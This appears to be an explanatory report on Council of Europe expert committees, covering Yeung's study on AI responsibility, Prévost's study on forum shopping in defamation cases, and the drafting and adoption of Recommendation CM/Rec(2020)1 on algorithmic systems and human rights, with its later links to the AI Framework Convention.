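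Keeping a person in charge does not solve the problem either. Supervisors may hesitate to overrule a system they believe to be more expert than themselves, and they may take the blame when it fails. Yeung borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish for people in this position. One of Elish's cases is the Air France crash of 2009, in which 228 people died. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The pilots suddenly had to fly the plane amid alarms and confusing readings. They made serious errors, but Elish argues that news coverage neglected how the automation had contributed to them.

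Other damage is spread so thinly that no victim has much reason to complain. Yeung's example concerns manipulation, the subject of the declaration. A voter who receives misleading political messages may choose a different candidate, but is unlikely to go to court over one vote. Misleading millions of voters this way can threaten an election. Human rights law handles such cases badly because it works mainly through individual complaints. This is Yeung's best argument for going beyond existing remedies, and it does not depend on whether machines are autonomous.

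### What Yeung proposed

In March 2019 the members asked Yeung to make the proposals in her appendix as concrete as possible and to keep them consistent with the draft recommendation. They wanted her to call for a "reinvigoration" of human rights protection rather than an overhaul. But they accepted that her study could go further than the recommendation and point to problems the recommendation did not yet address, because the study was the work of an independent expert and set no standards.

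Several of her proposals concern prevention. States could require a human rights impact analysis before anyone deploys an advanced system, and a public statement of how the designers resolved conflicts between values. They could also require tests before release and periodically afterwards, and create an accredited profession of algorithm auditors. The most serious applications might need approval from an independent authority, and some might deserve a ban.

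Other proposals address harm after it occurs. States could review their liability laws for gaps, decide who is responsible for harm by default, and require the technology industry to take out insurance. For harm spread thinly across many people, Yeung suggests collective complaints, possibly modelled on the procedure under the European Social Charter, the Council of Europe's treaty on social rights. Her list also includes a new "Convention on Human Rights in a Networked Digital Age" and a global observatory to track the combined effects of these technologies.

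Yeung used her freedom to suggest a new treaty, which goes well beyond anything a recommendation could contain. But she introduces the measures in the appendix as ideas for "further reflection and discussion", not as recommendations, and many of them begin with the word "consider", so a government could agree with them all without committing itself to anything. She also does not estimate the cost of the new authorities and observatory, although the members had raised the question of affordability.

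### The defamation study

The committee's other study had little to do with AI. None of its headings mentions algorithms, although the CDMSI Bureau had said that they would play a part in defamation. *Study on forms of liability and jurisdictional issues* (Prévost, 2019) is about choosing where to sue for libel, which it calls by the broader name "forum shopping". For example, a business owner who objects to an article in a local newspaper might sue in another country, where a few people have read it online and damages are higher. Forum shopping in defamation cases is also known as "libel tourism", a term that the barrister Geoffrey Robertson coined.

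The members disliked the term "libel tourism", calling it "rather laden" in September 2018 and "slightly derogatory" in March 2019. They objected that a claimant may have a legitimate choice of courts, because choosing between courts that could hear a case is part of the right of access to a court. Prévost's *Draft study on forms of liability and jurisdictional issues* (2018), dated three weeks after the September meeting, still had "The phenomenon of libel tourism" as its first heading. By May 2019 Prévost had changed it to "Forum shopping in defamation cases", and the final study mentions the older term mainly as a synonym.

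The new wording is more neutral, but the boundary remains unclear. Prévost first defines forum shopping as a choice based on the likely outcome, "even when" the case has little or no link to the country. That definition covers almost any well-advised claimant. A few lines later, Prévost uses the missing or far-fetched link to distinguish forum shopping from an ordinary choice of court. This second definition is more useful because a judge can test it.

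Prévost considers defamation laws compatible with freedom of expression if they are clear, protect people's reputations and lead to proportionate penalties. The danger usually lies in procedure. A journalist cannot predict where a claim will arise, and may face several claims in different countries over one statement. Some defendants cannot afford to appear in a foreign court, which puts the fairness of the trial in doubt. Some journalists keep quiet to avoid the risk. A few expensive cases could close newspapers and broadcasters with weak finances.

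The study covers two stages at which the law can encourage or restrain the practice. The first is the choice of court. Prévost examines 11 features of national law that may influence this choice, including time limits for claims, the burden of proof, the level of damages, the cost of proceedings and third-party funding. Default judgments, which courts give when a defendant does not appear, may also influence it. Some features can restrain the practice. Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, for example, a court may decline a case that a court elsewhere is better placed to hear.

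The second stage comes after the judgment, when the claimant tries to enforce it. Winning in a friendly court gains the claimant little if the defendant's money is in another country whose courts refuse to enforce the decision. Prévost considers three possible grounds for refusal: conflict with the public order of the enforcing state, fraud by the claimant, and an earlier judgment on the same matter.

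Prévost drew examples from nine member states: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Russia, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Committee members had asked for more material from civil law countries, and all but Ireland and the United Kingdom mainly follow that tradition. The study leaves out criminal defamation because criminal jurisdiction is usually based on territory, which gives claimants less choice of court.

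Prévost also identifies good practices that make forum shopping less likely or limit the damage to free expression. The members asked for "fairly soft language" in this part because they wanted a compilation of good practices without suggestions for future standards. In March they also supported moving these practices from a separate chapter into the conclusions of the two main chapters.

The committee asked Prévost only for good practices, a modest response to a mandate that mentioned "a possible standard-setting instrument". Others had already asked for more. In 2011 the free-expression representatives of four international organisations, including the UN, had called for a common approach to jurisdiction over internet content and fewer courts in which claimants could sue. A year later the Committee of Ministers itself issued a declaration on the "desirability of international standards"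 against forum shopping in defamation cases. In 2018 the European Parliament requested an EU directive against lawsuits that aim to silence independent media. The committee's request to Prévost left open whether the Council of Europe should write such standards.

### Why the ministers only took note of the studies

The CDMSI discussed both studies at its meeting of 4–6 June 2019. According to the Council of Europe's report, it welcomed them and endorsed their submission to the Committee of Ministers "to be taken note of and subsequently published". The Council of Europe's *Abridged report of the 16th meeting* (2019), a paper for the ministers' meeting of 18 September, lists the studies among the items for information. The only decision it requests is that the ministers take note of the CDMSI's report as a whole.

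Taking note of a text is much weaker than adopting it. When the Committee of Ministers adopted the declaration in February, it became the Committee's statement on behalf of the member states' governments. The declaration was not binding, but campaigners could quote it to a government as the governments' joint position. By taking note of a study, ministers acknowledge receiving it without agreeing to its contents. The printed edition of Yeung's study accordingly warns that its opinions "do not necessarily reflect the official policy of the Council of Europe".

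The Council of Europe promoted Yeung's published study in October in *Focus on responsible AI* (2019). In November, Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe presented it as background reading at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference, according to Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs* (2019). He introduced it together with the committee's draft recommendation, which governments had not yet adopted.

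## The recommendation, from first draft to adoption and later use (2018 to 2026)

The committee worked on the draft recommendation for its whole two years. In April 2018 the plan was for a text on how to curb the negative effects of algorithms on human rights. According to the Council of Europe, it might follow an earlier recommendation on internet intermediaries, which had one chapter on states' obligations and another on companies' responsibilities. By the end of their September meeting, the members were using the neutral title "human rights impacts of algorithmic systems" instead of the CDMSI Bureau's "opportunities and challenges". The title hardly changed after that.

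### Drafting, September 2018 to June 2019

At that meeting the members discussed a first draft by Julia Powles, the outside consultant who had stepped in for Perri. They wanted the preamble to explain the political and legal background, and the guidelines to contain all the instructions. The Council of Europe also records a request to separate states' obligations more clearly from companies' social responsibility. A state has negative obligations, such as not violating rights through its own software, and positive ones, such as passing laws that stop companies from violating rights. The members asked for new chapters on data analysis and modelling in both the part on states and the part on companies.

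The experts decided against detailed rules for particular sectors because their terms of reference were so broad, but they suggested using the media as an example. The adopted text does not include that example. It mentions media organisations as partners in consultation and literacy programmes and as possible users of companies' data. It does not address how platforms or newsrooms use algorithms to select news, which is odd for a text that began in a media committee.

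The next version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2018), dates from 12 November and opens with "data analytics and machine learning". Perri and Joe McNamee then revised the text as co-rapporteurs. According to the Council of Europe, when the members discussed this revision in March 2019, they asked for a preamble making clear that the recommendation also covered other automated processes. This was a sensible correction, because a welfare office can also wrongly refuse a benefit using fixed rules that a programmer wrote by hand, and the harm to the claimant is the same.

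The members also wanted the chapter on states to distinguish the systems that governments build or buy from the laws they should make for everyone else. They asked the co-rapporteurs to treat data protection and data quality separately. Data can be biased even if it was collected lawfully, and accurate data can still reveal too much about people.

In June the government delegates in the CDMSI welcomed the new structure and shorter wording. They asked for subtitles in bold and suggested a summary of the main obligations in the preamble. They also wanted a clear distinction between areas where states should regulate and areas where companies should develop their own standards, the Council of Europe reports. The adopted text has the subtitles but not this distinction. It sets out the duties of states and companies in separate chapters that cover largely the same subjects.

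### The summer consultation

The CDMSI then put the draft out for public comment. The Council of Europe's *Have your say on the draft recommendation on the human rights impacts* (2019) is dated 1 August, and its *Invitation to comment by 19 August 2019* (2019) gives the deadline as 19 August. Despite the holiday season, the committee received more than 50 sets of comments, some of them conflicting, from governments and others, including two departments of the European Commission.

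Those who commented included the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA, 2019). The digital rights group Access Now and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, commented jointly, and Access Now's *Experts are finished, politicians to deliver* (2019) sets out their main requests. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) had attended the committee's meetings as an observer. After the adoption, ECNL (2020) reported that the text included most of its suggestions, among them regular testing and transparent public procurement.

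The table sets some of the requests beside the adopted text.

| Who asked | Request | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Access Now and Wikimedia | Name freedom of assembly among the rights at risk | Named |
| Access Now and Wikimedia | Mandatory impact assessments for public authorities' systems, with independent review | Mandatory for high-risk systems, with independent expert review |
| Access Now and Wikimedia | Independent research on public benefit that takes account of marginalised groups | Included in almost the same words |
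| Access Now and Wikimedia | Keep states' impact assessments distinct from companies' due diligence | Companies have due diligence duties but should also carry out impact assessments |
| IFLA | Add libraries to the bodies that governments should consult | "Public libraries" included |
| IFLA | Set up an observatory on algorithmic systems, intellectual freedom and other rights | Not included |
| ECNL | Name civil society in the duties to consult on new laws and impact assessments | General duties to consult, without naming civil society |

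A match does not prove influence. Access Now said it mainly wanted to strengthen ideas already in the draft, and ECNL was present while members worked on the text. The library example is the most convincing because IFLA quoted the draft's list of bodies and added libraries to it, and the September version includes them.

The consultation draft recognised people's right to make themselves "illegible" to machines, for instance by feeding trackers misleading data, but allowed the law to restrict it. IFLA wanted any restriction to be transparent, proportionate and subject to due process. The adopted text also requires any restriction to be "necessary in a democratic society", a phrase from the European Convention that implies a test of proportionality.

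Companies' positions are harder to establish. Google and Microsoft attended the last meeting, but no written comments from either appear to be public.

### The last meeting and the changes after it

In September 2019 the co-rapporteurs and the Secretariat explained how they had reconciled the comments. On 24 September, after a line-by-line reading, the members reached consensus on the text, and no written objections followed. The Council of Europe reported that many members thought regular review and reporting would be of the "utmost importance" because the technology was changing so fast.

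*Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights* is the experts' final version of the recommendation. It went to the CDMSI's delegations in November, and the committee that oversees Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, gave an opinion on it. That committee's scientific expert, Alessandro Mantelero, had attended MSI-AUT's meetings to keep the two sets of standards consistent, but the committee still had many criticisms.

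In December the CDMSI approved the text with "some minor adjustments", according to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 17th meeting* (2019), and sent it for legal and linguistic checks. The report does not list the adjustments, so it is unclear which of the later changes came from the delegates, the checkers or the ministers. Many concern style, such as "effective" consultations in place of "meaningful" ones, but others are more than minor.

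The most important change concerns when duties begin. In the experts' version, many uses of algorithmic systems had "minimal potential" to harm an individual's rights and therefore triggered no duties for states or companies. The adopted text drops this exemption, so any potential for an adverse impact triggers duties for both. This benefits the people affected, but the adopted text also no longer defines "significant", although several provisions still depend on whether an impact is "significant". The experts had defined a "significant human rights impact", though in a circular way, as one that engages these duties.

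The data protection committee obtained three changes. It had suggested consultations by sector, and the adopted text provides for them "where appropriate". It had pointed out that a company's own staff can threaten data security, and the adopted text covers threats from staff as well as outsiders. The draft had required companies to offer people a choice about their data only if a system might significantly affect human rights. The committee objected to that condition, and the adopted text drops it.

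The text on trade secrets became weaker. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reported that under the November draft, governments should not buy a system if secrecy prevented a meaningful impact assessment. The adopted text says secrecy "should not inhibit" an effective assessment, but it contains no explicit instruction not to buy the system if it does.

### What the recommendation contains

The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 8 April 2020 as the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020). It has a preamble, nine requests to governments and an appendix of guidelines. The official announcement, the Council of Europe's *Algorithms and automation*, stressed the "precautionary approach", under which states should refuse systems that carry a high risk of irreversible damage or are too opaque for people to control. This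 goes well beyond the "regulatory restraint" that MSI-NET had advised in its study.

The guidelines define algorithmic systems as applications that perform one or more tasks such as gathering, sorting, classifying and inferring data, or selecting, recommending and deciding. These systems often use mathematical optimisation, and they automate activities to provide "adaptive services at scale and in real time". The definition includes AI but is much wider. The guidelines mention both email spam filters and predictive policing, so the way they classify systems by risk matters a great deal. They call a use "high risk" if it can have serious consequences for individuals, or if a lack of alternatives makes an infringement of rights especially likely.

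The chapters for states and companies have the same six headings. The table gives examples of their duties.

| Subject | States should | Companies should |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check data sets for bias, including data that stand in for race, gender or religion | Tell people that they can give and withdraw consent to all uses of their data |
| Testing | Test systems before, during and after deployment, and suspend any whose serious faults they cannot correct at once | Use diverse samples, and stop or adjust development that shifts risks onto particular groups |
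| Transparency | Make sure people know from the first contact that an algorithm is taking or aiding an important decision | Explain their systems in plain language and publish the number, type and outcome of complaints |
| Challenges to decisions | Guarantee a hearing, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision | Keep human reviewers accessible and offer remedies, including collective ones |
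| Research | Support independent research and protect whistle-blowers | Give researchers, the media and civil society access to relevant data |

Impact assessment is the main tool for prevention. Public bodies, and companies working for them, should assess the effects on human rights before a purchase, during development, at regular milestones and throughout use. For high-risk systems, the assessment should be mandatory and independent experts should review it. Assessments should also consider how the system might change existing institutions. Public authorities should not use a system if an assessment finds significant risks that cannot be reduced. If the system is already running, the authority should stop using it at least until it has dealt with the risk.

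The rules on public procurement address the risk of depending on a supplier. A city that relies on a company's software for transport planning may lose the staff who could do the work without it. If the company then withdraws the product for commercial reasons, residents lose the service. Under the rules, states should therefore keep enough knowledge, ownership and control to oversee what they buy, and have contingency plans for essential services. They should also publish the basic criteria and methods of the systems they use, and train the officials who buy them.

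The recommendation is not itself binding. Some passages restate obligations that already bind states under the European Convention, such as the duty not to violate rights. The rest is guidance, and its force is weaker still for companies unless a state turns it into law, because it relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are also voluntary. Inside Global Tech suggested that the chapter on states could serve as a roadmap for legislation and the chapter on companies as a reference for good practice. It added that EU laws often build on Council of Europe standards.

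### Objections

The data protection committee mainly objected that assessments were mandatory only for high-risk systems. It pointed out in its opinion that the modernised Convention 108 requires organisations to examine the likely impact of any processing of personal data before it starts, whatever the level of risk. The recommendation partly meets this objection because it also calls for assessments of all systems with "potentially significant" effects, but it does not make them compulsory. The committee acknowledged that the EU's data protection regulation formally requires assessments only where a high risk is likely.

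IFLA warned that human rights impact assessments could be long and expensive, and the data protection committee noted that the draft offered no method for them. The adopted text leaves states to develop the method together. Under it, governments should give regulators enough resources and build up expertise, and companies may adjust the scale of their measures to their means and to the severity of the possible harm. This division of the work is reasonable, but a small municipality that wanted to follow the guidelines in 2020 would still have had to find its own method and funding.

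The guidelines advise states to preserve other options where people depend on a company's algorithmic service. The committee objected that a hospital's alternative to AI image recognition might perform worse. This objection is less persuasive, because a state can keep a fallback available without using it every day. IFLA supported non-digital alternatives but identified the harder problem, which is that someone has to pay for two services and the non-digital one may offer less.

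The chapter on companies also has avoidable drafting flaws. The data protection committee explained that consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing personal data, yet the adopted text still gives people a choice about "all uses of their data". It also provides that tracking settings "should be set as default in opt-out mode". In ordinary usage, that means tracking is on until the user switches it off, but the same paragraph limits default collection to necessary data.

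ECNL would have liked an explicit duty to consult civil society and human rights organisations on new laws and during impact assessments. The fifth of the nine requests to governments already mentions both groups, but it is a general request for dialogue, and a ministry could satisfy it without inviting anyone to comment on a particular system.

### CAHAI and the Framework Convention

Governments had begun to consider something stronger than a recommendation before MSI-AUT finished its work. By June 2019 the ministers had called for a study of whether a legal framework on AI was feasible. On 11 September the Committee of Ministers created CAHAI, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, to carry out the study. MSI-AUT's last meeting was 12 days later, and its members offered to cooperate with the new committee. CAHAI first met in November, before the CDMSI had approved the recommendation,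 so the treaty project cannot have been a response to the finished text.

In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (December 2020), CAHAI used the recommendation's definition of algorithmic systems to explain what it meant by AI. The quotation differs from the official English text, with "adaptive services at scale" becoming "scalable" services, and reads like a translation from another language. CAHAI also cited the recommendation for the view that a system's impact depends on its purpose, accuracy, scale and setting as well as its design. According to Inside Privacy's *The Council of Europe Publishes Feasibility Study on Developing a Legal Instrument*, CAHAI concluded that existing rules were insufficient and proposed a mix of binding and non-binding instruments.

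The Council of Europe opened the binding instrument, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. Six months earlier, in AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and many other organisations had urged governments to make the draft cover the public and private sectors equally, with no blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The recommendation addresses both sectors and contains no such exemption, but it is not binding, so governments risk less by agreeing to it.

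### Later committees and implementation

At the December 2019 meeting where it approved the recommendation, the CDMSI elected Natali Helberger and McNamee to its next committee on digital technology, the Committee of Experts on Freedom of Expression and Digital Technologies (MSI-DIG). They were two of its seven state representatives, Helberger for the Netherlands and McNamee for Ireland. The CDMSI also made its outgoing chair, Thomas Schneider, its liaison with CAHAI, whose Bureau he had joined.

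Governments were supposed to translate the recommendation, bring their laws and practices into line with it and report on what they had done. Experts at Ukraine's broadcasting regulator had translated the text by 8 May 2020, a month after its adoption, according to an email on the mailing list of Internet Rights and Principles (2020). The translation does not show that any public body followed the guidelines.

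The last of the nine requests is that governments regularly review the measures they have taken, consult everyone concerned, and report both at home and within the Committee of Ministers. MSI-AUT's members had thought this review very important. The request sets no date or format for the reports and no penalty for failing to submit one. It is unclear whether any government has submitted a report.
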